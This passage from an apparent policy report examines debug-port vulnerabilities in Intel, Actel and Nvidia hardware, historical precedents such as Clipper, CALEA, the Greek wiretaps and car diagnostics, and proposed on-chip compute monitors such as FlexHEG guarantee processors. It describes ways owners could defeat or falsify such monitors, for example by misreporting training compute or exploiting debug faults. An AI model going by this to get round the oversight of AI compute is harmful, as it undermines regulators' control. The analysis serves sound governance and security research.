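Both accounts could be true, because a specification doesn't guarantee that every manufacturer follows it. Intel (2017) disclosed in April that even two lines of its own small computers, the NUC and the Compute Stick, had not properly restricted DCI to the BIOS. Someone with physical possession of the computer and high privileges might have enabled DCI by another route and obtained personal information. Intel rated the fault moderate and released a BIOS update.

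The following year, Intel's *DCI Policy Update* (2018) warned that settings on several families of Xeon server processors could let someone with limited physical access obtain a platform's secrets. Intel rated this fault as important and told manufacturers to disable DCI. The warning did not cover ordinary PCs because Intel expected them to have Secure Boot switched on, which stops an attacker from changing the setting, but Intel (2018) acknowledged that a PC with Secure Boot off could also be affected.

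Intel supplied corrected sample code for some of the server platforms and told manufacturers of others to review their own code. Manufacturers then had to release updates, and owners had to install them. A security-conscious bank would probably install them promptly, but an owner who wanted to interfere with a mandated monitor would have good reason to keep the old firmware. A regulator would therefore need to verify the firmware version as well as ask for updates.

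A software bug can also open a debug function that the maker has disabled, as a case involving Intel shows. Intel's chipsets contain the Management Engine, a separate processor that runs its own firmware. In November 2017, Intel (2017) disclosed eight vulnerabilities in this and two related systems. An attacker could run code hidden from the user and the operating system, and could also impersonate the Management Engine, which would undermine local attestation.

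In March 2019, the Positive Technologies researchers used the earlier flaw to activate VISA, a signal analyser inside the chipset. The company says VISA is off by default on commercial systems and that Intel probably uses it to check chips for faults. Once active, VISA could expose data from memory and signals from keyboards, displays and webcams.

Intel replied that the attack needed physical access and a flaw the company had already fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Intel Microchip Intercepts Signals, Reads Memory* (2019). It also rejected the researchers' description of VISA as undocumented, citing its public developer manual. NDTV (2019) reported that the researchers disagreed with Intel's response. Intel had a reasonable argument about the documentation, at least, but documenting a dormant function doesn't protect it, and the researchers had found more than one way to activate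 VISA.

### The Actel dispute

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that customers program with their own designs, which the manufacturer has to protect from copying and alteration. Actel, an American company that Microsemi acquired in 2010, developed the ProASIC3, an FPGA used in industrial and military systems. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported an undocumented function in the ProASIC3 and said they had extracted the secret key that activated it. By their account, someone with the key and a connection to the JTAG port could copy or replace a customer's design, disable the chip's security or permanently damage the chip.

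The electronics news site Evertiq reported that Microsemi denied the chip had any "designed feature" for bypassing the user's security. According to SecurityWeek, the company also said it checked shipped devices to ensure that the function was disabled. SecurityWeek repeated a question from The Register about whether the researchers had tested a new chip or a used one. Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* quotes Microsemi as saying it could not "confirm or deny" the claims.

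Later that year, Skorobogatov wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had reviewed the findings and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. If so, the two sides were describing the same circuit and disagreed about what to call it and whether it still worked in chips already sold.

In notes on the University of Cambridge's *Research project* page, Skorobogatov defended the word "backdoor" by defining it as an undocumented way into a system. By that definition, a reporting function described in a published law would not be a backdoor, but it would carry the same technical risk if one leaked key could open it on many chips. Skorobogatov wrote of a threat to "potentially millions of systems", which implies that the Actel key worked on chips other than the one it came from.

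Both sides had a commercial interest. Quo Vadis Labs, where Woods worked, owned and licensed the technique, while Microsemi marketed the chip as highly secure. The researchers had tested an industrial version because the military version was not on public sale, but they said both used the same silicon.

Skorobogatov found that many systems connected the JTAG port to a network so that owners could install updates remotely. In those systems, an attacker might not have needed to be near the chip. Remote reporting from an accelerator would create a similar connection.

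### Unsafe debug access on Nvidia systems

Two faults that Nvidia disclosed in September 2025 affected AI hardware. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) reproduces Nvidia's record of the first fault, which affected HGX and DGX, Nvidia's GPU platforms for data centres. A misconfiguration in the VBIOS, the firmware that starts a GPU, could let an attacker set an unsafe debug access level. The attacker needed local access but only low privileges, and Nvidia rated the attack as complex.

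The fault affected Hopper systems with firmware up to version 1.7.1 and Blackwell systems up to version 1.2.0, so later versions presumably correct it. Nvidia rated its severity 4.2 out of 10, or medium. The company named denial of service as the likely result and expected no loss of confidentiality. When the record appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of the fault. NIST's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025) describes the same problem in another component, LS10. Nvidia classed both faults as CWE-1244, so a count of CWE-1191 reports would miss them.

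Attestation would let a verifier reject GPUs still running the affected firmware, but only once Nvidia had discovered the misconfiguration. Until then, the firmware would have matched Nvidia's published reference values.

### Severity scores assume an outsider

Nvidia's score of 4.2 comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that combines the damage an attack could do with the difficulty of carrying it out. A fault scores lower if the attacker has to be at the machine or already have privileges on it. That makes sense for a company worried about intruders, but an accelerator's owner has physical access and privileges from the start.

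Intel's 2017 fault in the NUC and Compute Stick received a severity score of 4.7, partly because it required physical access and high privileges. Replacing those two requirements in the formula with the values for a network attack that needs no privileges raises the score to 8.3, which counts as high. The same change raises the Nvidia fault's score from 4.2 to 5.4, which is still medium because the attack is complex and the listed damage is limited.

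Even the adjusted figures don't measure harm to a governance scheme. Nvidia rated the loss of integrity as low for its current customers, but if a future GPU contained a mandated meter, a small change to one register could make every later report false. A regulator would need its own severity ratings and repair deadlines, because a maker that relied on the usual scores might leave such a fault until the next routine update.

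### Which faults makers could repair

The faults arose at different stages, and this largely determined whether a maker could fix them in products already sold:

| Case | Source of the fault | Access needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm devices | Design, plus permissions left on | Control of the operating system | No simple switch-off |
| Intel DCI | Configuration | Physical | Firmware update |
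| Intel Management Engine, used to reach VISA | Programming errors | Physical, according to Intel | Firmware update, except for the oldest versions |
| Actel ProASIC3 | Design and key handling | Connection to the JTAG port | New chip |
| Nvidia HGX and DGX | Configuration | Local, with low privileges | Newer firmware |

Configuration faults were the easiest to repair, but they could still last for years. Intel introduced DCI in 2015 and published its server warning in July 2018. Makers can also end support while machines are still in use. Intel planned no update for versions 6 and 7 of the Management Engine firmware because it no longer supported them. A mandate would have to require makers to maintain the reporting function for as long as the chips remained in use.

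Design faults are harder to fix. Actel developed its chips between 2002 and 2005, and Skorobogatov concluded in 2012 that only a new design could remove the function. Until then, protective measures could only make an attack slower and more expensive. Even a cheap FPGA is hard to replace when it is part of a larger machine, and replacing every accelerator in a data centre could cost billions of dollars. A regulator might therefore have to accept reports from hardware with a known fault.

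A key stolen through a fault can remain useful after the fault is fixed. After the Management Engine flaws, Intel therefore told owners that they had to update the software that renews the platform's keys as well as the firmware. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could undermine the attestation keys of Intel and AMD processors. Both companies responded that their protections were not designed to stop such attacks.

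### Locks that leave no record

These cases don't show how often debug locks fail. Researchers publish when they break a lock, and makers issue advisories when they have something to fix, but an unsuccessful attack usually produces no paper, advisory or CVE number. Skorobogatov, for example, says most of the chips tested over more than ten years were vulnerable, and names 33 manufacturers. His page lists dozens of the vulnerable chips but none that resisted attack, and it doesn't give the total number tested.

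Ning and Zhang's survey is more useful in this respect because they reported every device they checked. However, they checked only 11 devices, of which 8 had all permissions on. If the devices had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 39% to 94%. But they chose popular products and a variety of chips. They also checked default settings, not how well a locked debug interface resisted attack.

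Some failures also go unreported. An attacker who plans to use a fault has no reason to report it, and a maker may repair one quietly. Publication can be slow too. Skorobogatov briefed a British government department in August 2011 and was then asked to hold back the results while officials discussed their impact. The drafts became public only through an accidental leak the following May.

These gaps bias the published count in opposite directions, so nobody can correct for them by adjusting it. They are probably larger for AI accelerators than for phones. A researcher can buy a second-hand phone for a few hundred dollars and risk destroying it, but few can do the same with a $30,000 GPU. The number of published debug faults in accelerators may therefore be small because few outsiders have looked for them.

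## Privileged access required by law: Clipper, telephone networks and cars

Chip makers added debug ports for their own engineers. Governments have also required or promoted privileged access to devices and networks, with very different results. The US government launched the Clipper chip in 1993 and had given up on the idea behind it by 2000. Telephone networks still have the wiretapping functions that US law has required since 1994, although intruders have misused a similar function abroad. The diagnostic port that emissions rules required in American cars is now an everyday repair tool. A mandate for AI chips could turn out like any of these, depending on how much it exposes, to whom, and from how far away.

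### How Clipper worked

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls well enough to defeat a wiretap. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government persuaded the company to switch to an encryption chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), and agreed to buy a significant number of the devices in return. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the chip, called Clipper, as a way to protect the privacy of calls while letting police with legal authorisation listen to criminals.

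Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key and releases it only under agreed conditions. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the process:

1. The factory gave each chip a secret "unit key" and split a copy of that key into two parts. Each of two government agencies received one part.
2. For each call, the chips encrypted the conversation with a new session key. They also sent a "law enforcement access field", which contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key that the unit key could unlock.
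3. Investigators who had tapped the line opened this field with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips, and read the serial number.
4. They sent the serial number and proof of their legal authority to both agencies, which released their parts of the unit key.
5. They combined the parts, recovered the session key and decrypted the conversation.

The two agencies were NIST and a division of the Treasury, according to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994). To rebuild the key, investigators compared the two parts bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. With four bits instead of the real 80, the parts 0110 and 1101 would give the key 1011. Someone who held only 0110 would have to consider all 16 possible keys, so neither agency could learn anything useful from its own part.

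This custody arrangement was stronger than an ordinary debug lock's, and it resembles the joint approval that Petrie and Aarne propose for AI chips. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch of the same government, so the split gave a foreign buyer little reassurance. The unit key also stayed the same for the life of the chip. Under the Justice Department's procedures, the investigators' equipment would lose the ability to decrypt a chip's calls when the wiretap order expired, but the chip could not enforce this.

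Private use of Clipper was formally voluntary, and NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) calls use of the standard "totally voluntary" even for federal agencies. But export rules made the choice less free. The government classed encryption as a munition, and Blaze says it made clear that a company selling encryption the government could not break would never get an export licence. Using Clipper gave companies a chance at a licence, although the White House promised only to consider licences case by case. Makers of advanced AI chips also depend on US export rules, so a government could put similar pressure on them without passing a general mandate.

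### Why the government dropped key escrow

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, experimented with a related chip on a card supplied by the NSA and found that its check on the access field was too weak. A user with only ordinary access to the device could send a field that the receiving chip accepted but that was useless to investigators, while keeping the full benefit of the encryption.

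NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the flaw did not expose anyone's conversations. It also quoted Blaze's draft, which said that 28 minutes was too long to set up a telephone call. Government researchers had known that a user could defeat the access feature with enough time and trouble, and had accepted this. NIST thought that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would simply use a different device or add a second layer of encryption.

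That was a reasonable defence of a telephone, but it would not work for a monitor on an AI chip. The owner of a training cluster could easily spare 28 minutes at the start of a run lasting months. Blaze's finding is also a close precedent for a dishonest owner, because the device's legitimate user could defeat the government's access and still be protected by the encryption.

Opposition had begun well before Blaze's discovery. NIST received comments on the proposed standard from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments, so they don't measure public opinion, but they did identify practical problems. Many objected that the encryption method was secret, so outsiders couldn't check it. NIST replied that secrecy was essential because otherwise someone could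 build a compatible device without the escrow feature.

Blaze believes that the flaw may have hastened the end of key escrow but that the scheme would have failed anyway. A growing database of keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper required special hardware just as encryption in software was becoming almost free. AT&T was the only company to produce a full product. By early 1996 it had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone devices across four models, and only two of those models contained the Clipper chip.

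The government tried other forms of key escrow before abandoning the effort in 2000. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) attributes the decision to pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and resistance from some US allies. The government relaxed its export rules, and companies built strong encryption without escrow into ordinary products. NIST withdrew Clipper's technical standard as obsolete in October 2015.

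Some of these reasons apply to AI chips more strongly than others. Allies could object to an American key in their data centres just as they objected to key escrow, and Nvidia has cited Clipper in its case against hardware controls. But a developer can't replace an accelerator with free software, so the economic objection is weaker. A chip that reports only its location or a total also wouldn't require its customers' encryption keys to be held in escrow.

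Clipper's supporters also overestimated how much encryption would harm police work. According to Abelson and colleagues, an FBI unit warned in 1992 that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps might be intelligible. Blaze found that US authorities reported encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from obtaining the evidence. Blaze is one of Abelson's co-authors, so the two sources are not fully independent, and the 2010 figure predates the spread of end-to-end encryption in popular messaging apps. Even so, a predicted loss of oversight may arrive much later than a mandate's supporters expect.

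### A wiretapping duty for telephone companies

Congress took a different approach in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to be able to isolate a particular customer's calls and call records and deliver them to investigators with legal authorisation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended this duty to broadband providers and some internet telephone services in 2005. The National Research Council lists CALEA among the government's tools for influencing encryption policy, but the law doesn't ban strong encryption.

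CALEA specifies what a network must be able to do but leaves the design to industry, and the government can't require a particular piece of equipment. A company doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Congress also authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to existing networks, which removed one of industry's objections.

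The telephone company keeps control of the access. By law, an interception on its premises requires both legal authorisation and the active involvement of one of its employees, so police have no key that opens every telephone switch. A comparable rule for AI chips would let a regulator request a reading from a cloud provider but not take one directly. This would work only where the provider was willing to act against its customer, and it would be of little use when the provider was training its own model.

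Abelson and colleagues report that the NSA found security problems in every switch submitted to it for testing against government wiretapping requirements. They don't say how many switches it tested or how serious the problems were. They also cite an IBM researcher who found in 2010 that a Cisco design for intercepting internet traffic was insecure. Several European carriers had already installed versions of it. Overall, they judge that such weaknesses have led to exploitation in "a small but troubling number of cases".

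### The Greek wiretaps

The best-documented case happened in Greece, where CALEA does not apply. Intruders used the wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 telephones between August 2004 and March 2005. Their targets included the prime minister, senior ministers, military officers and peace activists.

*The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, traces the vulnerability to a software upgrade in early 2003. The upgrade included code that copies a call to a second line. Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer of Vodafone's switches, sold the software for managing and auditing wiretaps separately, and Vodafone had not bought it. The network could therefore intercept calls but lacked the system that normally recorded who had requested each interception. With those records, an audit could have compared the requests with the taps in operation.

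In a newspaper report that Schneier quotes in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, Vodafone says nobody told its managers about the function, while Ericsson's head in Greece says the company had mentioned it through its sales staff and manuals. Ning and Zhang found similar gaps in what buyers could learn about Arm's debug permissions.

The intruders also added their own software to the switches and concealed it from Vodafone's staff. Installing the audit system might not have exposed them, because software that could hide itself might also have altered the audit. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend checking such systems from a separate computer. Vodafone found the software only because an update to it interfered with some text messages in January 2005, and the company asked Ericsson to investigate.

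Vodafone then removed the software before police could trace the telephones receiving the copied calls. It later lost access logs in an upgrade and destroyed visitor records under its normal retention policy. The Greek communications privacy authority fined it €76 million. A law requiring monitoring of AI chips would need to specify what an operator must preserve after a suspected breach, because the obvious response, reinstalling the firmware, could erase the evidence.

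No court has established who was responsible. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) reports that Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official that year. It also quotes an unnamed former US intelligence official who said the NSA had installed the taps with Greek approval for the 2004 Olympics, then secretly reactivated them. If this account is correct, the misuse began with a party that had legitimate access for a limited purpose, and security controls against outsiders would not have prevented it.

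### What Salt Typhoon does and doesn't show

Salt Typhoon is the name Western companies and officials use for a hacking group, backed by the Chinese government, that broke into telecommunications companies. In a joint statement with the FBI, CISA (2024) confirmed a "broad and significant" espionage campaign. The hackers stole customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. CISA also confirmed that they copied some information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders.

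The hackers had therefore reached information connected with lawful surveillance. The statement gives no cause for the breaches, so it doesn't support the conclusion of many commentators that CALEA had given the hackers their way in. Telephone companies would have records of court orders even without CALEA, although the law probably made those records and the systems around them more standardised and more attractive to spies.

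Other evidence points to poor security across the networks. In August 2025, US and allied agencies said the attackers had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws in network equipment. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government had been warned four years earlier that weaknesses in national networks had created a "perilous" situation. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a congressional finding that a Chinese state-owned carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Traffic crosses many networks, so this alone doesn't show that the carrier took part.

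Individual companies' experience also suggests that the wiretapping duty was not decisive. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), the group compromised hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon. T-Mobile has the same duties under CALEA but largely avoided a widespread breach by detecting the hackers early. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable to a compromised system in a data centre near Seattle.

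A law that mandates a function can leave unclear for decades who must secure it. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA obliged telephone companies to protect their networks from unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November, after a change of administration. Lawmakers who required reporting from AI chips could avoid a similar dispute by stating in the law who must secure the reporting function.

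A foreign government can learn from a list of wiretap requests which of its agents are under suspicion, even if the list contains no recordings. Abelson and colleagues mention an earlier case in which Chinese hackers gained access to Google's database of surveillance targets. A regulator's register of AI chips, with their owners, locations and computing totals, could likewise be valuable to a spy with no access to the chips.

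### The diagnostic port in cars

Car diagnostics are a more encouraging precedent. From the 1996 model year, US rules required nearly all new cars and light trucks to have a standard diagnostic system, OBD-II, with a 16-pin socket near the driver's seat. Regulators wanted to find cars whose emissions equipment had failed in use.

The car's computer checks that equipment as the car runs. For example, it compares oxygen readings from before and after the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust. If the readings become too similar, the converter has probably failed, so the computer stores a fault code and turns on a warning light. An inspector with a reader can see the code, the conditions when the fault occurred, and whether the car has completed its other self-tests. The system usually infers emissions from the state of the equipment rather than measuring the regulated pollutants at the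 tailpipe.

Under the Clean Air Act, access to the emissions diagnostics "shall not require any access code" or a device available only from the car's maker. Independent garages can therefore use inexpensive readers to diagnose many makes of car. In many states, inspectors also use the port in place of a tailpipe test. Drivers benefit directly, so they have a reason to want the port to work.

A driver who can't afford a repair can try to pass an inspection by erasing the fault codes just beforehand. Erasing them also resets the car's self-tests, so an inspector can reject a car with too many incomplete tests. From around the 2010 model year, regulators also required "permanent" fault codes, which a code reader can't erase and which disappear only after the car's own checks no longer detect the fault. Dishonest inspectors have also connected the code reader to a healthy car instead of the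 one under inspection. Newer cars transmit their identification number, which helps authorities catch this.

These measures show that regulators can make a mandated instrument harder for owners to cheat after it is in use. However, permanent codes took about 14 years to introduce and applied only to new cars. AI chips may become obsolete much sooner than cars, so a regulator might have time for only one or two such corrections before owners replace the hardware.

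### From an emissions socket to control of the car

The law required carmakers to provide emissions data through the socket, but they also used it for their own maintenance and programming. In many cars the socket connected directly to the internal network that links the engine, brakes and other systems. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues showed that a computer connected to the socket could stop the engine and disable the brakes of a test car.

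Those attacks required someone to get inside the car. Thieves in Britain got into BMWs and used the socket to program new keys, and BMW offered owners a fix in 2012. Physical access then became less necessary as drivers began plugging in wireless devices, such as those insurers use to record driving. Foster, Prudhomme and colleagues showed in *Fast and Vulnerable* (2015) that an attacker could take over one of these devices remotely and interfere with a car's brakes. The emissions rules did not require the wireless device or the connection to the brakes, but the two together exposed the port to remote attacks.

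Some manufacturers responded by adding a gateway between the socket and the rest of the car. Fiat Chrysler introduced one in 2018, more than 20 years after the port became standard. A mechanic can still read fault codes without permission but needs authorisation for more intrusive functions, such as operating a component to test it. Arm makes the same distinction between watching a chip and controlling it.

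Independent repairers complained that such gateways gave car makers power over their business. In October 2023, the European Union's highest court ruled that Fiat Chrysler's Italian company could not require independent repairers to register and connect to its server, because EU vehicle law did not provide for those conditions. A manufacturer's security lock can therefore conflict with a legal right of access. Cloud companies and repairers might raise similar complaints if a mandate for AI chips let Nvidia alone control the locks and decide who could open them.

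### Volkswagen and the honest instrument

The Volkswagen emissions case showed that a mandated instrument has limits when its maker is dishonest. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

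The cars had working diagnostic ports and had been passing inspections for years. Volkswagen wrote both the software that ran the engine and the software that decided what counted as a fault, so it could deliberately reduce the pollution controls without the car's computer reporting a failure. Encrypting or signing the port's output would not have helped, because the deception took place before the data reached the port.

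Many cars can also report a checksum of their engine software, which inspectors can compare with a list of approved values. This can expose an owner who has installed unapproved software, but it could not expose Volkswagen, whose approved software was itself deceptive. Nvidia's attestation also relies on the manufacturer's honesty.

Investigators discovered the fraud by taking measurements that Volkswagen did not control. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted nitrogen oxides at roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. California's regulator then ran its own tests and questioned Volkswagen until it admitted the deception. For AI chips, the equivalent would be to compare a meter's total with independent evidence, such as a data centre's electricity use,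 or to run a known workload and check whether the meter counted it correctly.

The mandate could still be enforced after the instrument had failed. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine. Such a penalty may deter a chip maker with large sales in the regulator's country, but it would matter much less to a foreign state that had secretly altered its own chips.

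### Scope, reach and custody

The three kinds of access differ in ways that matter for an AI-chip mandate:

| | Clipper | Telephone interception | Car diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, with export incentives | Required of US carriers | Required of car makers |
| Scope | Full content of encrypted calls | Calls and records of chosen customers | Emissions faults, though other functions often share the socket |
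| Remote reach | Yes, wherever investigators could tap the line | Yes, through the carrier's network | No, unless someone attaches a wireless device |
| Custody | Two federal agencies | The telephone company | No key for emissions data; often the maker for other functions |
| Status | Abandoned | In use | In use |

The diagnostic port in cars caused the least harm while it was used only for a narrow purpose and by someone at the car. It could work without secret keys because emissions faults are not very sensitive. An AI chip's location might be similarly safe to disclose to a regulator, but a detailed record of its workload would not be. A location check also has to work from a distance, so even this narrow function would lack one of the port's original protections, the need for physical access.

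Telephone interception combines broad access with remote control in a few central places. A system that collected readings from every large data centre would have a similar structure. It would be safer if it received only totals and could not send commands, because an intruder could then steal or falsify data but not stop the chips.

Three cases are too few to tell which of these features mattered. Intelligence agencies have strong reasons to tap a prime minister's telephone but almost none to read a family car's oxygen sensor, and the car port might have a much worse record if its data had been worth stealing. Governments are already very interested in AI accelerators, so the Greek case may be a better guide to the attackers a mandate would face, even if the chip reported something as simple as an emissions fault.

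### Rules that close debug ports

Product-security rules have meanwhile begun to push makers in the opposite direction. ETSI EN 303 645 is a European standard for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers. Its 2020 edition states, "Where a debug interface is physically accessible, it shall be disabled in software." ETSI revised the standard in 2024, but it remains a baseline for consumer products and doesn't cover data-centre accelerators. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

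Disabling an interface in software is also a weaker requirement than blowing a permanent fuse, as the firmware faults in Intel and Nvidia products showed.

Britain turned part of the standard into law through its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, whose security duties took effect in April 2024. The duties cover passwords, a contact for reporting security problems, and a statement of how long the product will receive updates. They don't include the standard's provision on debug interfaces.

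The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, reaches much further because it covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. It would probably cover an accelerator sold in the EU. Makers must protect products from unauthorised access and design them to "limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces", but the Act doesn't mention JTAG or require them to close every debug port. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents began in September 2026, and under the text as adopted, most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

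The Act also requires makers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases, or for less time if they expect the product to have a shorter life. That would partly address the problem of makers ending support while machines are still in use. But an owner could keep running an accelerator after the support period, and a fault found in its meter then might go unrepaired.

None of these rules would necessarily forbid a reporting function. A maker could document it, require authentication and give it a channel that reaches only the meter, which would fit the Act's requirement for controlled access. But if the only route to the meter ran through the main debug port, the maker would have to keep that port usable in every chip, when it might otherwise disable it permanently.

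## Proposed designs for monitoring on AI chips

Researchers have proposed three main ways for an AI chip to track its computation. A maker could reuse the performance counters already in the chip, add a separate processor that monitors the chip from inside a sealed enclosure, or spread thousands of small circuits across the chip that stop it from working without a current licence. All three designs use techniques from chip debugging. But a regulator would also need to prevent the owner from falsifying the count and to cover thousands of chips working together, and existing debug techniques don't provide a way to do either.

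### Early designs and what followed

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's account of a training run afterward. In Ansari's summary, firmware on each AI chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and compute a hash of it. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips. Petrie and Aarne explain that the developer would then have to produce full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that lead from one snapshot to the next. The inspectors could rerun part of the training to see whether it gave the same result.

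Copying a chip's memory through a debug port is similar, but a hash is much easier to move. Copying 80 GB through JTAG would take about 18 hours, whereas a typical hash is only 32 bytes. Sampling also limits the inspectors' work. If a forbidden training run used 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 chips, an inspector who chose 50 chips at random would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). However, the developer would have to reveal a great deal about the model. Shavit suggested rerunning the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted, and left a provably secure and efficient protocol to future work.

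Two reports in January 2024 put more emphasis on control. According to Ansari, a RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described "Offline Licensing", in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. At that speed, a 30-day training run would take more than eight years. The paper compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee. RAND's other proposal, "Fixed Set", would allow fast connections only within a group of chips approved in advance.

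In its report that month, CNAS proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was invalid or out of date, or if the chip lacked a current operating licence where the rules required one. It could also support attestation. CNAS suggested starting with licences in the firmware of exported chips, then making chips tamper-evident and eventually tamper-proof. It also recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips, which would have produced some of the test results that regulators lack.

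Later in 2024, researchers began to develop "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEGs. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for a processor on each device that would check whether a computation complied with the rules. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo's suggested inputs included performance counters and analysis of runtime traces, both standard debugging tools.

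The designers soon relaxed the first requirement. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) still wanted any attempt at tampering to destroy the accelerator. By April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) had made destruction optional. In this version, tampering would always erase the chip's secret keys, which would stop it from signing reports, and owners could choose to use the system only to verify claims. Ansari reports that the designers had come to doubt their original plan for fully automatic compliance checks, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

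### Why one chip's count is not enough

Suppose that 10,000 chips each perform an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

A training run on 10,000 chips might total just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Each chip would have performed only about 10²¹ of them, a ten-thousandth of the total, and would need almost 800 years to reach the threshold alone. Even an accurate count from one chip can't reveal a large training run, because the count would be the same if all 10,000 chips had been working on unrelated jobs.

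The sum of all the counts in a data centre is an upper limit on the computation used by any training run there, but it doesn't show what the chips were doing. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing power to run finished models and 20% for training, when the whole data centre is training one model. In the example above, the developer would declare about 2 × 10²⁴ operations of training, well below the EU threshold, and the meters' total would be consistent with both the false account and the true one. A developer could also describe one long training run as several unrelated ones. To detect either deception, a verifier would need to know which chips had contributed to which model.

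### Reusing performance counters

The easiest way to build a meter would be to use the H100's existing counters of arithmetic operations, but nothing currently signs their totals. The obvious choice is to sign them with the private key that Nvidia already installs in each GPU for attestation, so the regulator would depend on Nvidia's certificate, as customers do now. A firmware update might be enough to add this function. Petrie and Aarne note that recent Nvidia GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small control processors, some of which power a component with access to everything in the GPU. Firmware in that component could observe the chip closely, and an owner would find signals inside the chip harder to alter than those on a cable. But secure boot accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a regulator would need Nvidia's help to add the function.

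No one has yet built a count that the owner can't reset, or a way to keep counting in confidential mode. The count would also need stronger protection, since Ansari rates these debugging counters the weakest of the three routes against a determined adversary. The RAND paper warned that the H100's existing security features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

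The FlexHEG design puts the monitoring in a separate "guarantee processor", which shares a tamper-protected enclosure with the accelerator. According to Petrie and Aarne, this processor could observe the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. Power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes to the hardware, so the processor could use them to check the other observations.

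In the strongest version, the guarantee processor also controls an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. The processor then doesn't have to rely on the accelerator's own records of what it sent and received. A maker could build the interlock into the chip, but outside engineers might be able to add one sooner by modifying or replacing the network adapter. Nvidia's ConnectX adapters, for which the company already issues debug tokens, are one possible starting point.

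The network adapter is a convenient place for an interlock partly because it handles relatively little data. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB per second with its own memory, 900 GB over NVLink and 128 GB with the wider network. But an interlock at the adapter would miss the data that neighbouring GPUs exchange over NVLink. It could fill this gap by reading the accelerator's memory directly, though a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

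#### Counting across chips

Petrie and Aarne also describe how guarantee processors could combine their counts:

1. Each accelerator restarts to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
2. The processor increases the count as the accelerator works.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, the processor attaches a log with a separate count for every accelerator that could have contributed to that data.
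4. The receiving processor adds any new entries to its own log. Where both logs contain the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

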